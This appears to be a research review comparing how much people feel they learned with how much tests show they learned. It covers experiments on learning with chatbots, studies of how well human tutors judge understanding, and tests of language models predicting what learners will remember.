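| Fluent rather than hesitant short video (Carpenter's 2013 experiment) | Higher | No reliable difference | About 10 minutes |
| Confident rather than hesitant lecture (Carpenter and colleagues) | Instructor rated higher, predictions similar overall | No consistent difference | None, 10 minutes or 24 hours |
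| Active physics class rather than lecture (Deslauriers and colleagues) | 0.56 SD lower | 0.46 SD higher | None |
| Active medical class rather than lecture (Boedeker and colleagues) | 0.56 SD higher | 0.27 SD higher | None |
| Watching a skill 20 times rather than once (Kardas and O'Brien) | Higher | No reliable difference | None |
| Screen rather than paper, at one's own pace (Ackerman and Goldsmith) | Predictions less accurate | Lower | Same session |
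| Unhelpful pictures added to text (Serra and Dunlosky) | Higher | No improvement | Same session |
| AI text, AI podcast or human-written text (Johal) | More confident students scored higher in all three | No reliable difference at first, later quiz unequal | None and about 4 hours |
| Calculus with a highly rated professor (Carrell and West) | Higher ratings | Higher in calculus, lower in later courses | Same semester, then later semesters |

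Felt learning matched measured learning for the medical classes, the statistics workshops and the useful diagrams, and student ratings matched exam results in calculus. Of these four cases, only calculus was followed up in later semesters, when higher ratings went with worse results.

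## Felt and measured learning after using a chatbot

Unlike most experiments on lectures, videos and text, several on chatbots have tested people two to 45 days after they studied, so they show what people remember when they no longer have the AI. Fewer of these chatbot experiments also asked people how much they thought they had learned.

### Higher scores with unchanged self-ratings

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned 211 Middlebury College undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) with or without access to AI. Starting from a short introductory text, they had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone could use ordinary web sources, and students in the AI group also had ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o.

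The students then rated their knowledge from 0 to 10 and took an unaided test of five multiple-choice questions. About a week later, 204 of them came back, answered ten new questions and wrote another essay, all without AI.

| Measure | Average without AI | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge after studying (0–10) | 4.79 | +0.02 |
| Test score after studying (%) | 56.3 | +6.7 |
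| Self-rated knowledge a week later (0–10) | 3.83 | +0.18 |
| Test score a week later (%) | 49.5 | +5.1 |

Both effects on test scores were statistically significant, unlike either effect on self-ratings. The figures compare everyone in the two groups, although only about 68 percent of the students with access to AI used it. Among those who did, the estimated immediate gain was 10 points. Students with access to AI cheated more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain at most about a third of the immediate gain.

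The self-ratings did rise when students learned. In the group without AI, the average rating rose from 1.6 before studying to 4.8 afterwards, while scores rose from 31 to 56 percent, or about one rating point for every eight percentage points. At that rate, the extra 6.7 percentage points from AI should have raised ratings by about 0.8, far more than the observed 0.02. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, but it suggests that students did not notice the extra gain even though it was large enough to show on the rating scale.

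Students with access to AI rated their enjoyment of the session 0.66 points higher out of 10, but did not rate their knowledge any higher. This also suggests that an easier or more pleasant session does not always inflate felt learning.

### A fairly accurate belief in the same study

After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked the students how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have answered correctly in the other group. The difference between the two answers measures how much each student believed AI had affected their score.

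| Average estimate (% correct) | Students with access to AI | Students without access |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 37.2 | 37.5 |
| Own score in the other group | 33.4 | 62.7 |
| Implied effect of AI | +3.8 | +25.2 |

The measured effect was 5.1 points, so the estimates from students who had had access to AI were close, while the other students overestimated the effect about fivefold.

Both groups underestimated their scores by about 14 points; the average score was 51 percent. Lucky guesses may explain some of this, since students may not count them when estimating their scores.

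Students with access to AI underestimated their actual score by roughly 16 points, and they underestimated what they would have scored without AI by about as much. They were still nearly right about how much AI affected their scores, because most of the error cancelled when they subtracted one estimate from the other.

Students could rate their own knowledge without comparing learning with AI to learning without it. A student who had learned more with AI and one who had learned less without it could both choose a 5, because neither knew how the other group felt. To answer the question about the effect of AI, every student had to compare the two conditions. Similarly, people in the experiments by Koriat and colleagues allowed for forgetting only when they had several intervals to compare.

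The accuracy of this belief needs some qualification. The p-value for the measured effect (0.027) implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.6 points, so an average guess of 1 or 9 points would also have fitted the data. Individual guesses varied a good deal, and many students with access said that AI had made no difference, which was correct for the third who had not used it. Students with access also thought that AI had helped other people by 10.6 points, which is probably too high. However, the subgroups that gained most from AI also believed they had gained most, which is hard to explain by luck.

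Access to AI seems to have made students' beliefs more realistic, but experience with AI does not always do this. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Becker and colleagues (2025) on experienced software developers, who expected AI tools to speed them up by 24 percent. After using the tools, the developers still believed they had been about 20 percent faster, but they had been 19 percent slower. The Middlebury students had just taken a test without AI, which may have given them a better basis for their estimates.

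### Chatbots compared with note-taking

In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues compared chatbot use to note-taking, a study method already known to help. They recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven English schools and analysed the results of 344. Most of the 61 excluded pupils had missed or not finished the second session, or knew much more about one topic than the other.

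Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. For one passage, they used a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. For the other, one group took notes without the chatbot, and a second group used the chatbot and took notes. Three days later, the pupils took unannounced tests.

| Average score after three days | First group: chatbot | First group: notes | Second group: chatbot | Second group: chatbot and notes |
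|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (out of 20) | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Taking notes led to better scores than using the chatbot on all three measures, with an advantage of 0.44 standard deviations for facts and 0.38 for comprehension. Adding note-taking to chatbot use produced much smaller gains of 0.13 and 0.14 on those two measures, and none in free recall. One reason may be that many pupils copied their notes from the chatbot. For about a quarter of them, more than 70 percent of the three-word sequences in their notes matched its answers.

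Pupils rated each activity on five-point scales straight after finishing it. In the first group, they rated the chatbot 0.41 points higher than notes for helping them understand and learn the text, although it led to lower scores. They also rated it 0.68 points more enjoyable. When they rated how well they had performed, the average difference between the two activities was 0.00 points.

In one group, 42 percent of students preferred the chatbot to note-taking, although the paper's abstract says that most did. Another 27 percent preferred notes, and the rest had no preference or were unsure. In the other group, half preferred combining the chatbot with notes and 16 percent preferred the chatbot alone.

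The pupils' reasons suggest that those who preferred the chatbot were not always misjudging how well it helped them remember. They mostly said that it helped them understand, answered their questions, or was easy and quick to use. Only four of their reasons concerned remembering, compared with 18 from the smaller number of pupils who preferred notes. Some pupils also asked about things outside the passage, such as why America was afraid of communism, and the tests did not measure what they learned that way.

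No pupils were assigned only to read a passage, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot helped or harmed learning compared with reading alone. The comparison may also have favoured note-taking because it was more familiar to the pupils. About half often or always took notes when studying, while about 15 percent used chatbots that often.

### Weaker learning or faster forgetting

A low score three days or six weeks later can mean that people learned less or that they forgot faster. To tell which, researchers need to test people right after they learn and again later. Bergh and Vassar (2026) did this with 55 computer science students in Sydney in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*. The students had up to 30 minutes to complete three short exercises in the programming language C. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could use Google with its AI features switched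 off. Everyone then answered ten open questions about the exercises without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

| Average score (%) | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises, with the tool | 89 | 69 |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41 | 53 |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39 | 52 |

ChatGPT raised scores by 20 points while people were using it, but when first tested without it, they scored 12 points lower on recall than the other group. The gap hardly changed over the next two days, which suggests that ChatGPT users learned less initially rather than forgot faster. This is less certain because both groups took the same quiz twice, and the first attempt was retrieval practice that may have slowed forgetting.

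Some of the questions were about details of the solutions students had submitted. One required students to reproduce a line of their own code. Right after the session, 85 percent of the web-search group could do this accurately, compared with 48 percent of the ChatGPT group. Students who had let ChatGPT write the code had less reason to remember it, so the quiz partly measured how well students remembered doing the work. It was a weaker measure of how well they could program afterwards.

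Bergh and Vassar asked students how much of the submitted code was their own, but not how much they had learned. The average answer was 45 percent with ChatGPT and 81 percent without. The ChatGPT users therefore knew they had contributed less, although they may not have realised they would remember less.

Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer to test students. In this experiment, 120 business students in Brazil had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT, and the other half had to use sources such as textbooks, articles and ordinary web searches. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5 percent and the other group 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

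Only 85 of the 120 students took that test. Dropout rates were almost equal in the two groups, but the students who came back may have differed from those who did not. Barcaui assigned each student one topic to present, while the test covered all the topics, so scores may have depended partly on what students learned from one another. Nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI.

Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but the experiment included no test straight after the presentations. The paper's forgetting curves start from an assumed score of 100 percent for both groups, so the lower final score could equally come from weaker initial learning.

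### Time saved and learning lost

In both experiments, the students with ChatGPT spent less time on the task. The Sydney students worked for 16 minutes on average with ChatGPT and 24 minutes without it. The Brazilian students reported studying for 3.2 hours with it and 5.8 hours without it.

When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in test scores shrank from 11 points to 6.5 but remained statistically significant. This suggests that shorter study time explains part of the gap. However, students reported their own hours, and the paper's figures for those hours are inconsistent. The means and standard deviations imply a t statistic of about 10.8, but the paper reports 4.92.

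Adjusting for time also removes part of ChatGPT's effect, because ChatGPT changes how long people work. It can mean comparing unlike people, since a ChatGPT user who studied for as long as a typical non-user was probably unusually diligent. Bergh and Vassar avoided these problems by not adjusting for time. The unadjusted gap of 11 points is easier to interpret because it estimates what happens when students can use ChatGPT and decide when to stop.

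At Middlebury, by contrast, both groups had 35 minutes and used about 33. Students with access to AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result is about learning per unit of time. Outside a laboratory, many students would use AI to finish sooner, and the lost study time could outweigh the benefit.

Differences in study time cannot explain every loss. The English pupils spent only 0.8 minutes less with the chatbot than with notes, and adjusting for this difference did not change the results.

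### Explaining ideas or doing the work

People can ask a chatbot to explain carbon capture or to write their essay on it. Contractor and Reyes call the first use augmentation and the second automation. They had a language model classify each student's ChatGPT conversations and found that 49 percent of users had used ChatGPT only for augmentation, mostly by asking for explanations, and 32 percent only for automation. The table compares each type of user with students who had no access.

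| Effect in standard deviations | Asked for explanations | Had AI do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight after studying | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Essay quality, with AI available | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Essay quality a week later, without AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The contrast is clearest in the essays. Students who had AI do the work handed in much better essays on the first day, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had access to it. The programming exercises showed the same gap between assisted performance and learning.

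The test results support the distinction less strongly. Both types of user scored higher than students without access, and a week later the two types differed by only 0.1 standard deviations. None of the effects after a week was statistically significant in these smaller groups. Students also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic from the start.

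Other experiments that Contractor and Reyes cite fit the distinction better. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students with standard GPT-4 solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam taken without it. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised homework scores and lowered exam results. The losses were concentrated among students whose homework was unusually fast and accurate, which suggests that they had the AI do it.

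Somi Joo, Changjun Lee and Daeho Lee published an experiment in *Interactive Learning Environments* in June 2026. In it, 88 university students worked through high-school-level questions in three stages, according to Sungkyunkwan University's press release *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*. The researchers randomly assigned students to use GPT-4o while understanding the concept, solving the problem or reviewing the answer (Illingworth, 2026, *You Did Not Learn That With AI*). Students who used it to solve problems scored higher on a later test than those who used it only to understand the concept.

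The group that used AI for problem solving did better than the group that used it for explanations, which suggests that explanations are not always the better use of AI. This may be because the problem-solving group had to make sense of the concept alone before getting any help. When people use AI is also a separate question from how much of the work they hand over.

Within the problem-solving group, the students who relied on AI most scored lower on the test but reported learning more and being more satisfied. Illingworth concludes that the tool causes this false confidence. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the researchers assigned students to a stage but did not control how heavily they relied on AI within it. Students who found the problems hard may have relied on AI more, scored lower because they were already struggling, and felt that they had learned a lot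 because they knew so little at the start.

### Chatbots that ask more of the user

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, changed how the chatbot behaved. They randomly assigned 85 people, most of them students, to one of four versions:

- The standard version gave a complete answer.
- The explain-back version asked users to put its answer into their own words and then corrected them.
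- The contrast version raised counterarguments and common misconceptions.
- The guided-hints version led users through a problem in steps and held back the solution.

Every participant spent a few minutes learning an academic concept and up to 15 minutes on a puzzle about weighing coins. Right after each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded the answers.

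On the concept task, users of the standard version rated their understanding at 4.65 and had the lowest average grade, 1.90 out of 3. Users of the explain-back version rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, and had an average grade of 2.36. The overall difference in grades between the four versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.156). On the puzzle, users of the standard version also had the lowest average grade, 1.40 out of 4. Users who got guided hints did best, scoring 1.14 standard deviations higher than users of the standard version, a reliable difference.

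Eleftheriou and colleagues describe the users of the standard version as overconfident and the explain-back group as well calibrated. These ratings cannot show either, because they were not predictions of a grade. They do show that a group can rate its understanding highly and still get low grades.

It is also unclear which feature helped, because all three alternatives gave shorter answers than the standard version and offered summaries and quizzes. The paper reports that the explain-back group finished the concept task faster, but the sign of the test statistic suggests that the group took longer. If so, the extra time may have contributed to their higher grades.

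None of these tests came after a delay. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) does report a follow-up, about three days after people completed two writing tasks. Among those who had received prompts to monitor their own thinking during the first task, 65 percent remembered what that task was about, compared with 46 percent of the others. For the second task, which they did without the prompts, the figures were 54 and 38 percent. Only 159 people answered the follow-up for both tasks, and the estimates are very imprecise. Remembering the topic of a piece of writing also requires much less than understanding it.

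In *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, Ballotti (2026) made some students wait before they could use AI, but this added difficulty did not significantly improve learning. Practising with AI lowered performance on the learning test, but the students did not show the overconfidence that earlier studies had reported.

### The average effect and the range around it

Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of a class to about the 57th percentile. The average comes from a random-effects model, in which the true effect can differ between experiments, so the average does not predict how much any particular chatbot will affect learning.

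The individual results they describe range from the loss of 0.19 in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues to gains of about 0.4. Trials in schools and whole courses have mostly measured exam results rather than felt learning, and their findings are also mixed. Teacher-guided practice with a chatbot raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations, and a tutor based on the course text raised exam results by 0.34, but the homework study by Strömberg and colleagues found losses.

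The average provides little evidence about delayed retention. Contractor and Reyes identify only two other experiments that measured it, one after 24 hours and one after a week, each with a gain of 0.41. Bergh and Vassar say that what appears to be the second experiment found no significant difference in retention. Both descriptions can be right, because a small experiment can produce a fairly large estimate that is still compatible with no effect. The loss Barcaui found after 45 days is not among the retention results they list.

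The results differ partly because the comparison groups did different things. The Middlebury students without AI had a short text and the web, while the English pupils without a chatbot took notes. The same chatbot could be better than a web search and worse than note-taking, so a gain in one experiment is consistent with a loss in the other. In the programming study, the comparison group wrote most of its own code, which prepared it well for questions about that code.

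People's goals may also matter. The Middlebury students knew from the start that they would take a test, and each correct answer improved their chance of winning money. The programmers had exercises to finish, and the Brazilian students had a presentation to give. Students have more reason to ask for an explanation when they expect a test than when they only have to hand in something the AI can produce for them. No experiment described here varied only the goal.

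The models also differed, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5, all well behind current ones. A better model can give clearer explanations, but it can also do more of the learner's work, so newer models could either raise or lower these results.

### Which self-reports matched the results

The table arranges the evidence by what people judged. Unless it says otherwise, the entries compare using a chatbot with not using one.

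| What people judged | Self-report | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge (Contractor and Reyes) | No difference | Higher at once and after a week |
| Effect of AI on own score, with access to AI (Contractor and Reyes) | +3.8 points | +5.1 points after a week |
| Effect of AI on own score, without access (Contractor and Reyes) | +25.2 points | +5.1 points after a week |
| Helpfulness, compared with notes (Kreijkes and colleagues) | Higher | Lower after three days |
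| Own performance, compared with notes (Kreijkes and colleagues) | No difference | Lower after three days |
| Own understanding, standard chatbot (Eleftheriou and colleagues) | High | Lowest grades straight afterwards |
| Perceived learning, heavier users compared with lighter ones (Joo and colleagues) | Higher | Lower |

People's ratings of their own knowledge or performance did not indicate which method had worked better, whether the chatbot had raised or lowered scores. Ratings of helpfulness favoured the chatbot even when it led to lower scores. At Middlebury, where the average effect on scores was positive, 88 percent of those who used AI called it helpful, so high helpfulness ratings can accompany either higher or lower scores.

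The only self-report close to the measured effect came from students who had had access to AI and were asked, just after a test without it, how much that access had changed their score. One experiment is not enough to show that this question would work elsewhere. The self-report was also close only as an average over about a hundred students, which is little evidence that any one of them was right.

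These experiments do not show that chatbots generally make people overconfident about what they have learned. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, the AI users who overestimated their scores were judging answers they had given with AI's help. At Middlebury, students underestimated their unaided scores by about 14 points, with or without earlier access to AI.

None of the four experiments that tested people's knowledge after at least a day reported a judgement of learning in the strict sense. The Middlebury students estimated their scores after taking the delayed test, the English pupils rated how well they had done the task, and the other two experiments reported no ratings of learning. Nobody in these experiments read a chatbot's explanation and predicted how much of it they would know days later, so how far people overestimate or underestimate what they will retain remains unmeasured.

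## How well tutors and language models judge whether they were understood

Anyone who explains something also has to judge whether the explanation worked. Human tutors often do this by asking the learner. In the Moon example, the user gave the usual answer, "that makes sense", without being asked.

### "Do you understand?"

Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, compared what students said to their tutors with how well the students did in the course. All 27 students were taking research methods at Memphis State University and had to attend two tutoring sessions, so the sample was not limited to struggling students. The tutors were three graduate students who knew the subject but had little training in tutoring, which is typical of tutors in schools. Each session lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered a topic students usually find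 hard, such as graphs or factorial designs. The researchers could transcribe 44 of the 54 sessions.

Graesser, Person and Magliano (1995) report in *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring* that tutors asked 82 percent of the questions in the sessions they studied. About 35 percent of the tutors' questions were general checks such as "Do you understand?" or "Okay?". Students said yes to 57 percent of these checks and no to 7 percent, and did not answer the rest. Students asked about 21 questions per session, so a typical tutor must have made more than 30 checks per session and heard "no" only two or three times.

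The table shows how students' behaviour in the sessions correlated with their results in the course.

| What the tutor could observe | Exam scores | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks answered "yes" | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Share of checks answered "no" | 0.42* | 0.20 |
| Share of answers that were complete | 0.32 | 0.43* |
| Share of answers that were wrong, vague or missing | −0.52* | −0.49* |
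| Number of questions the student asked | −0.22 | −0.34 |

(An asterisk marks correlations that were significant at the 5 percent level. The third and fourth rows are about answers to questions on the subject.)

When tutors asked students whether they understood, answering "yes" was almost unrelated to exam scores, but students who answered "no" more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). Person and colleagues suggest that people need to know something about a topic before they can notice what they don't understand. The best guide to what students understood was how they answered questions about the material. For example, a complete answer to "What is a t-test?" was that it is a procedure for deciding whether the means of two groups differ statistically, while a vague answer was "Ya know, two samples and all". Students who asked a larger share of "why", "how" and "what if"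 questions also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.44), but such questions were only 22 percent of those students asked.

Person and colleagues offer two explanations for why students so often said they understood. Students may have been polite, since saying "no" can sound like a criticism of the tutor, or they may have believed that they understood. The study cannot separate the two. The difference matters for chatbots, because people have less reason to be polite to a machine but could be just as wrong about what they know. Politeness may also lead tutors to avoid difficult questions that could embarrass a student. In these sessions, 60 percent of the questions needed only a short answer.

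The correlations are imprecise because they come from only 25 students. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.45 for "yes" and from 0.03 to 0.70 for "no", so the difference between them is also uncertain. Because only 10 percent of the exam questions covered material from the tutoring sessions, the results show which students were doing well in the course. The researchers did not check whether any particular "yes" was true.

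### What tutors think their pupils believe

A more direct method is to ask tutors what their pupils believe and compare the answers with what the pupils say. Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, did this with university students who were teaching 13- and 14-year-olds how blood circulates. Twice during each session, the pupil drew and explained the path of the blood while the tutor drew and explained what they thought the pupil believed. Each tutor taught one pupil freely, then another by only prompting them in general terms to explain the material, without supplying any facts. Some data were lost to equipment failures, leaving 15 pairs.

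Tutors identified a pupil's overall picture of the circulation 82 percent of the time when it was correct, but only 15 percent of the time when it was not. These percentages imply that about 17 of the 30 pupils' drawings were correct and that tutors judged 16 of the 30 accurately. Assuming that every pupil was right would have been slightly more accurate.

Tutors recognised 63 percent of the facts that pupils had missed but only 7 percent of the wrong ideas that pupils expressed. When tutors only prompted pupils to explain, they noticed 13 percent of the wrong ideas, compared with none when they taught freely. This may be because they heard more of the pupils' thinking. However, only five pairs provided data on free teaching, and every tutor taught freely first, so practice could also explain the improvement.

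The same three researchers published a fuller analysis in 2004. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) reports that the 2004 analysis found tutors overestimated how much pupils correctly understood and underestimated how much they misunderstood. The researchers attributed this to tutors starting from their own correct understanding and not adjusting enough for the pupil.

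Herppich and colleagues tested whether experienced teachers avoid this error. They paired 21 biology teachers and 25 biology students, as tutors, with pupils aged about 12 or 13. The teachers had taught for 13 years on average, but both groups had similar knowledge of blood circulation. Each pair worked through a text one sentence at a time. The pupils drew the circulation halfway through and at the end, and the tutors drew what they thought the pupils believed. The researchers scored every drawing from 0 to 11, with 10 or 11 meaning the overall picture was correct.

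| Average score | Pupils, halfway | Tutors' estimate, halfway | Pupils, end | Tutors' estimate, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught by teachers | 6.10 | 8.29 | 8.05 | 10.00 |
| Taught by university students | 6.88 | 7.92 | 7.84 | 10.12 |

Both groups overestimated their pupils' scores, by about two points at the end of the session, and the teachers were not reliably more accurate. By then, tutors thought nearly every pupil had the correct picture. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.9, compared with 2.7 for the pupils' scores. The tutors also became more confident in their estimates as the session went on, but no more accurate.

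Experience did make confidence a better guide to accuracy. Teachers who were more confident in their estimates overestimated less (a correlation of −0.56 at the end), but the university students' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Since the teachers' estimates hardly varied, their confidence was probably higher with pupils who had understood. This suggests they noticed signs of trouble in other pupils but did not lower their estimates enough.

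### Reading pupils' keywords and summaries

Writing a summary or keywords some time after reading a text can help readers judge how well they understood it, and reading what they wrote might help a teacher judge this too. Engelen, Camp and colleagues tested this in *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (2018) with 14 Dutch primary-school teachers and 255 of their pupils, aged about 12. The pupils read six texts of about 300 words each. Some then listed up to five keywords for each text, some wrote summaries and some wrote nothing. Each pupil predicted how many of five multiple-choice questions they would get right on each text. The teacher read anything the pupil had written and also predicted the pupil's scores.

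The teachers could not tell which texts a particular pupil had understood better. Their relative accuracy, measured by gamma, averaged −0.02, where 0 is chance, and neither keywords nor summaries reliably improved it. The pupils' predictions were little better, at 0.10. However, the teachers' average predictions were close to the pupils' average scores. For pupils who had written nothing, the teachers predicted 2.99 correct answers out of five, and the pupils got 3.16. The teachers showed little of the overconfidence that Herppich and colleagues found in tutors.

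Engelen and colleagues then gave keywords and summaries from 20 of these pupils to 15 teachers without the pupils' names, so the teachers could not rely on what they already thought of a child. Gamma was 0.23 for keywords and −0.10 for summaries. The teachers now underestimated the pupils. On the texts with summaries, for example, they predicted 1.78 correct answers when the average was 2.93. Children can apparently answer questions about a text they summarise badly.

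The results were poor partly because the pupils' writing contained little usable evidence. The number of main ideas among a pupil's keywords did not reliably predict the test score, and two trained raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the points in the summaries. The tests were also short and unreliable, which would have made the judgments look less accurate than they were. A teacher who sees only the finished summary also can't feel how hard it was to remember the text while writing it, as the writer can.

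Teachers are much better at judging which pupils do well overall. Engelen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 75 studies that found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements and pupils' achievement. Person and colleagues' correlations also compare students with one another. Good answers may therefore help a tutor recognise a strong student without showing which explanations that student understood, and the tutor needs that information to decide what to explain again.

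### Speakers and listeners

People also overestimate how well others understand them when the message is only a sentence long. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to convey one particular meaning while saying ambiguous sentences aloud, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", which leaves open who is on the bicycle. Speakers consistently overestimated how often listeners understood the intended meaning. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, speakers who had been warned still thought their intonation had made the meaning clear.

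Keysar and Henly also tested people who overheard the sentences and knew what the speaker meant. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker had conveyed the meaning. This casts doubt on the idea that tutors overestimate pupils only because they know the right answer. Trying to convey the meaning seems to contribute to the overestimate. Keysar compares this to people feeling they have a better chance in a lottery when they choose the numbers themselves. If the same is true of teaching, a colleague who knows the subject could judge an explanation better than the person giving it, although a lesson differs in many ways from one ambiguous sentence.

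The listener may not notice the failure either. *Illusions of understanding*, a Language Log post, quotes a later experiment with Chinese speakers and listeners. The speakers thought listeners had understood them 70 percent of the time, and the listeners thought they had understood 85 percent of the time. The real figure was about 44 percent. In a hospital study described on the University of Chicago's *All research* page, junior doctors handed over their patients to colleagues at the end of a shift. For 60 percent of the patients, the colleague did not realise which piece of information the departing doctor considered most important, yet the doctors rated the handovers as high in quality.

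### Language models predicting what people will remember

A language model could avoid some of these errors, since it has no pride in its explanations and can compare a learner's words with a very large amount of text. Huff and Ulakçı (2024), in *Judgment of Learning*, tested whether models can predict which sentences people will remember. They used garden-path sentences, which readers misinterpret at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house". Each followed a sentence that either fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or did not ("Bill likes to play golf").

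In the experiment, 78 people each read 22 pairs of sentences and rated how memorable the second sentence was, from 1 to 10. They then saw 44 garden-path sentences, half of them new, and said which they had read before. The session took about 15 minutes. The researchers gave the same pairs and question to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and collected 100 ratings per pair from each. They calculated how strongly each set of ratings predicted what people recognised.

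| Source of ratings | Slope, fitting context | Slope, unfitting context |
|---|---|---|
| People, rating for themselves | 0.167 (0.018 to 0.316) | 0.104 (0.005 to 0.202) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.013 (−0.147 to 0.172) | 0.044 (−0.087 to 0.175) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.026 (−0.143 to 0.194) | 0.016 (−0.108 to 0.139) |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 (−0.159 to 0.248) | 0.027 (−0.090 to 0.143) |

(A higher slope means that the ratings predicted recognition better. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.)

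People's own ratings predicted what they recognised, but none of the models' ratings reliably did. These results do not establish Huff and Ulakçı's conclusion that the models lack an ability that people have. All six of the models' confidence intervals include the corresponding slope for people, so the experiment could not rule out that the models predicted as well as people did.

The comparison also favoured the people because they were rating sentences for themselves and knew, for example, if their attention had wandered. The models had only the sentences and no information about any reader. A fairer test would use one person's ratings to predict what another person remembers, which Koriat found works moderately well for word pairs. Few explanations resemble garden-path sentences, and passing a recognition test after a few minutes is very different from explaining something a week later.

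A companion experiment had a more positive result. Ulakci et al. (2025), in *Towards a psychology of machines*, collected ratings of the same sentences from GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave 85 people a surprise recognition test. Both models rated the sentences as more memorable in fitting contexts, and people recognised them better in those contexts. This is compatible with Huff and Ulakçı's result. The models' ratings matched the difference between fitting and unfitting contexts, but Huff and Ulakçı analysed each context separately, so they tested only the harder task of predicting which sentences people would recognise within one context.

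These models are now old. A later conference abstract, Ulakci and Huff's *Judgments of Learning in Humans and LLMs*, reports results for the same three OpenAI models, so it does not show whether newer ones do better.

### Estimating knowledge from a conversation

A chatbot can usually use everything the learner has said, not just a single sentence. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested how well GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, could use such evidence. Ten university students had solved chemistry problems in a computer tutor while saying what they were thinking. For each of 630 steps, the model estimated the chance that the student would get the next step right. The researchers gave it only the student's last remark in one version, and added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback in the other.

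The students got about 36 percent of the steps right. The model's average estimate was 69 percent when it had only the last remark and 83 percent when it had the fuller record, so more information made it more overconfident. The extra information hardly helped the model tell right steps from wrong ones, raising the area under the curve from 0.53 to 0.57, where 0.50 is chance.

When the researchers asked the model for a right-or-wrong judgement instead of a probability, its overestimate fell from 33 points to 6 with only the last remark to go on, and from 47 to 20 with the fuller record. A developer could therefore correct much of the overconfidence without making the model any better at recognising which steps a student will get wrong. Borchers and colleagues used short, general instructions and did not train the model for the task. Ten students are also too few to show how well it would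 do with others.

Models can do better with training. Knowledge tracing uses a learner's earlier answers to estimate what they know and predict their next answer. Traditional methods need a list of right and wrong answers. Researchers have adapted them to conversations, where a learner may reveal a misunderstanding in a half-finished sentence.

Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do this in mathematics tutoring. At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and produces a score for the word "GOOD" and another for "BAD" as descriptions of the student's ability. The difference between them is the ability estimate, θ. The difference between its scores for "HARD" and "EASY" gives the difficulty of the tutor's next question, d. A standard formula from educational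 testing turns these into a prediction:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

Here α is a number learned in training that sets how strongly the gap between ability and difficulty affects the predicted chance of a correct answer. If α is 1, a student with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance for one of difficulty 2. Estimating ability and difficulty separately means a wrong answer to a very hard question need not count as evidence that the student has learned nothing.

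On conversations with real students from Eedi, an online mathematics platform, the area under the curve was 0.65. Methods that used only the record of right and wrong answers scored 0.52 to 0.56, so the students' words added useful information. The separate difficulty estimate added very little, since an earlier language-model method had also reached 0.65. On a second set of conversations, in which GPT-3.5 played the student, the figure was 0.77. The two sets differ in other ways, but a developer who tests a tutor only on simulated students could easily overestimate how well it judges real students' understanding. A language model also labelled the students' answers as correct or incorrect, so labelling errors could affect all of these figures.

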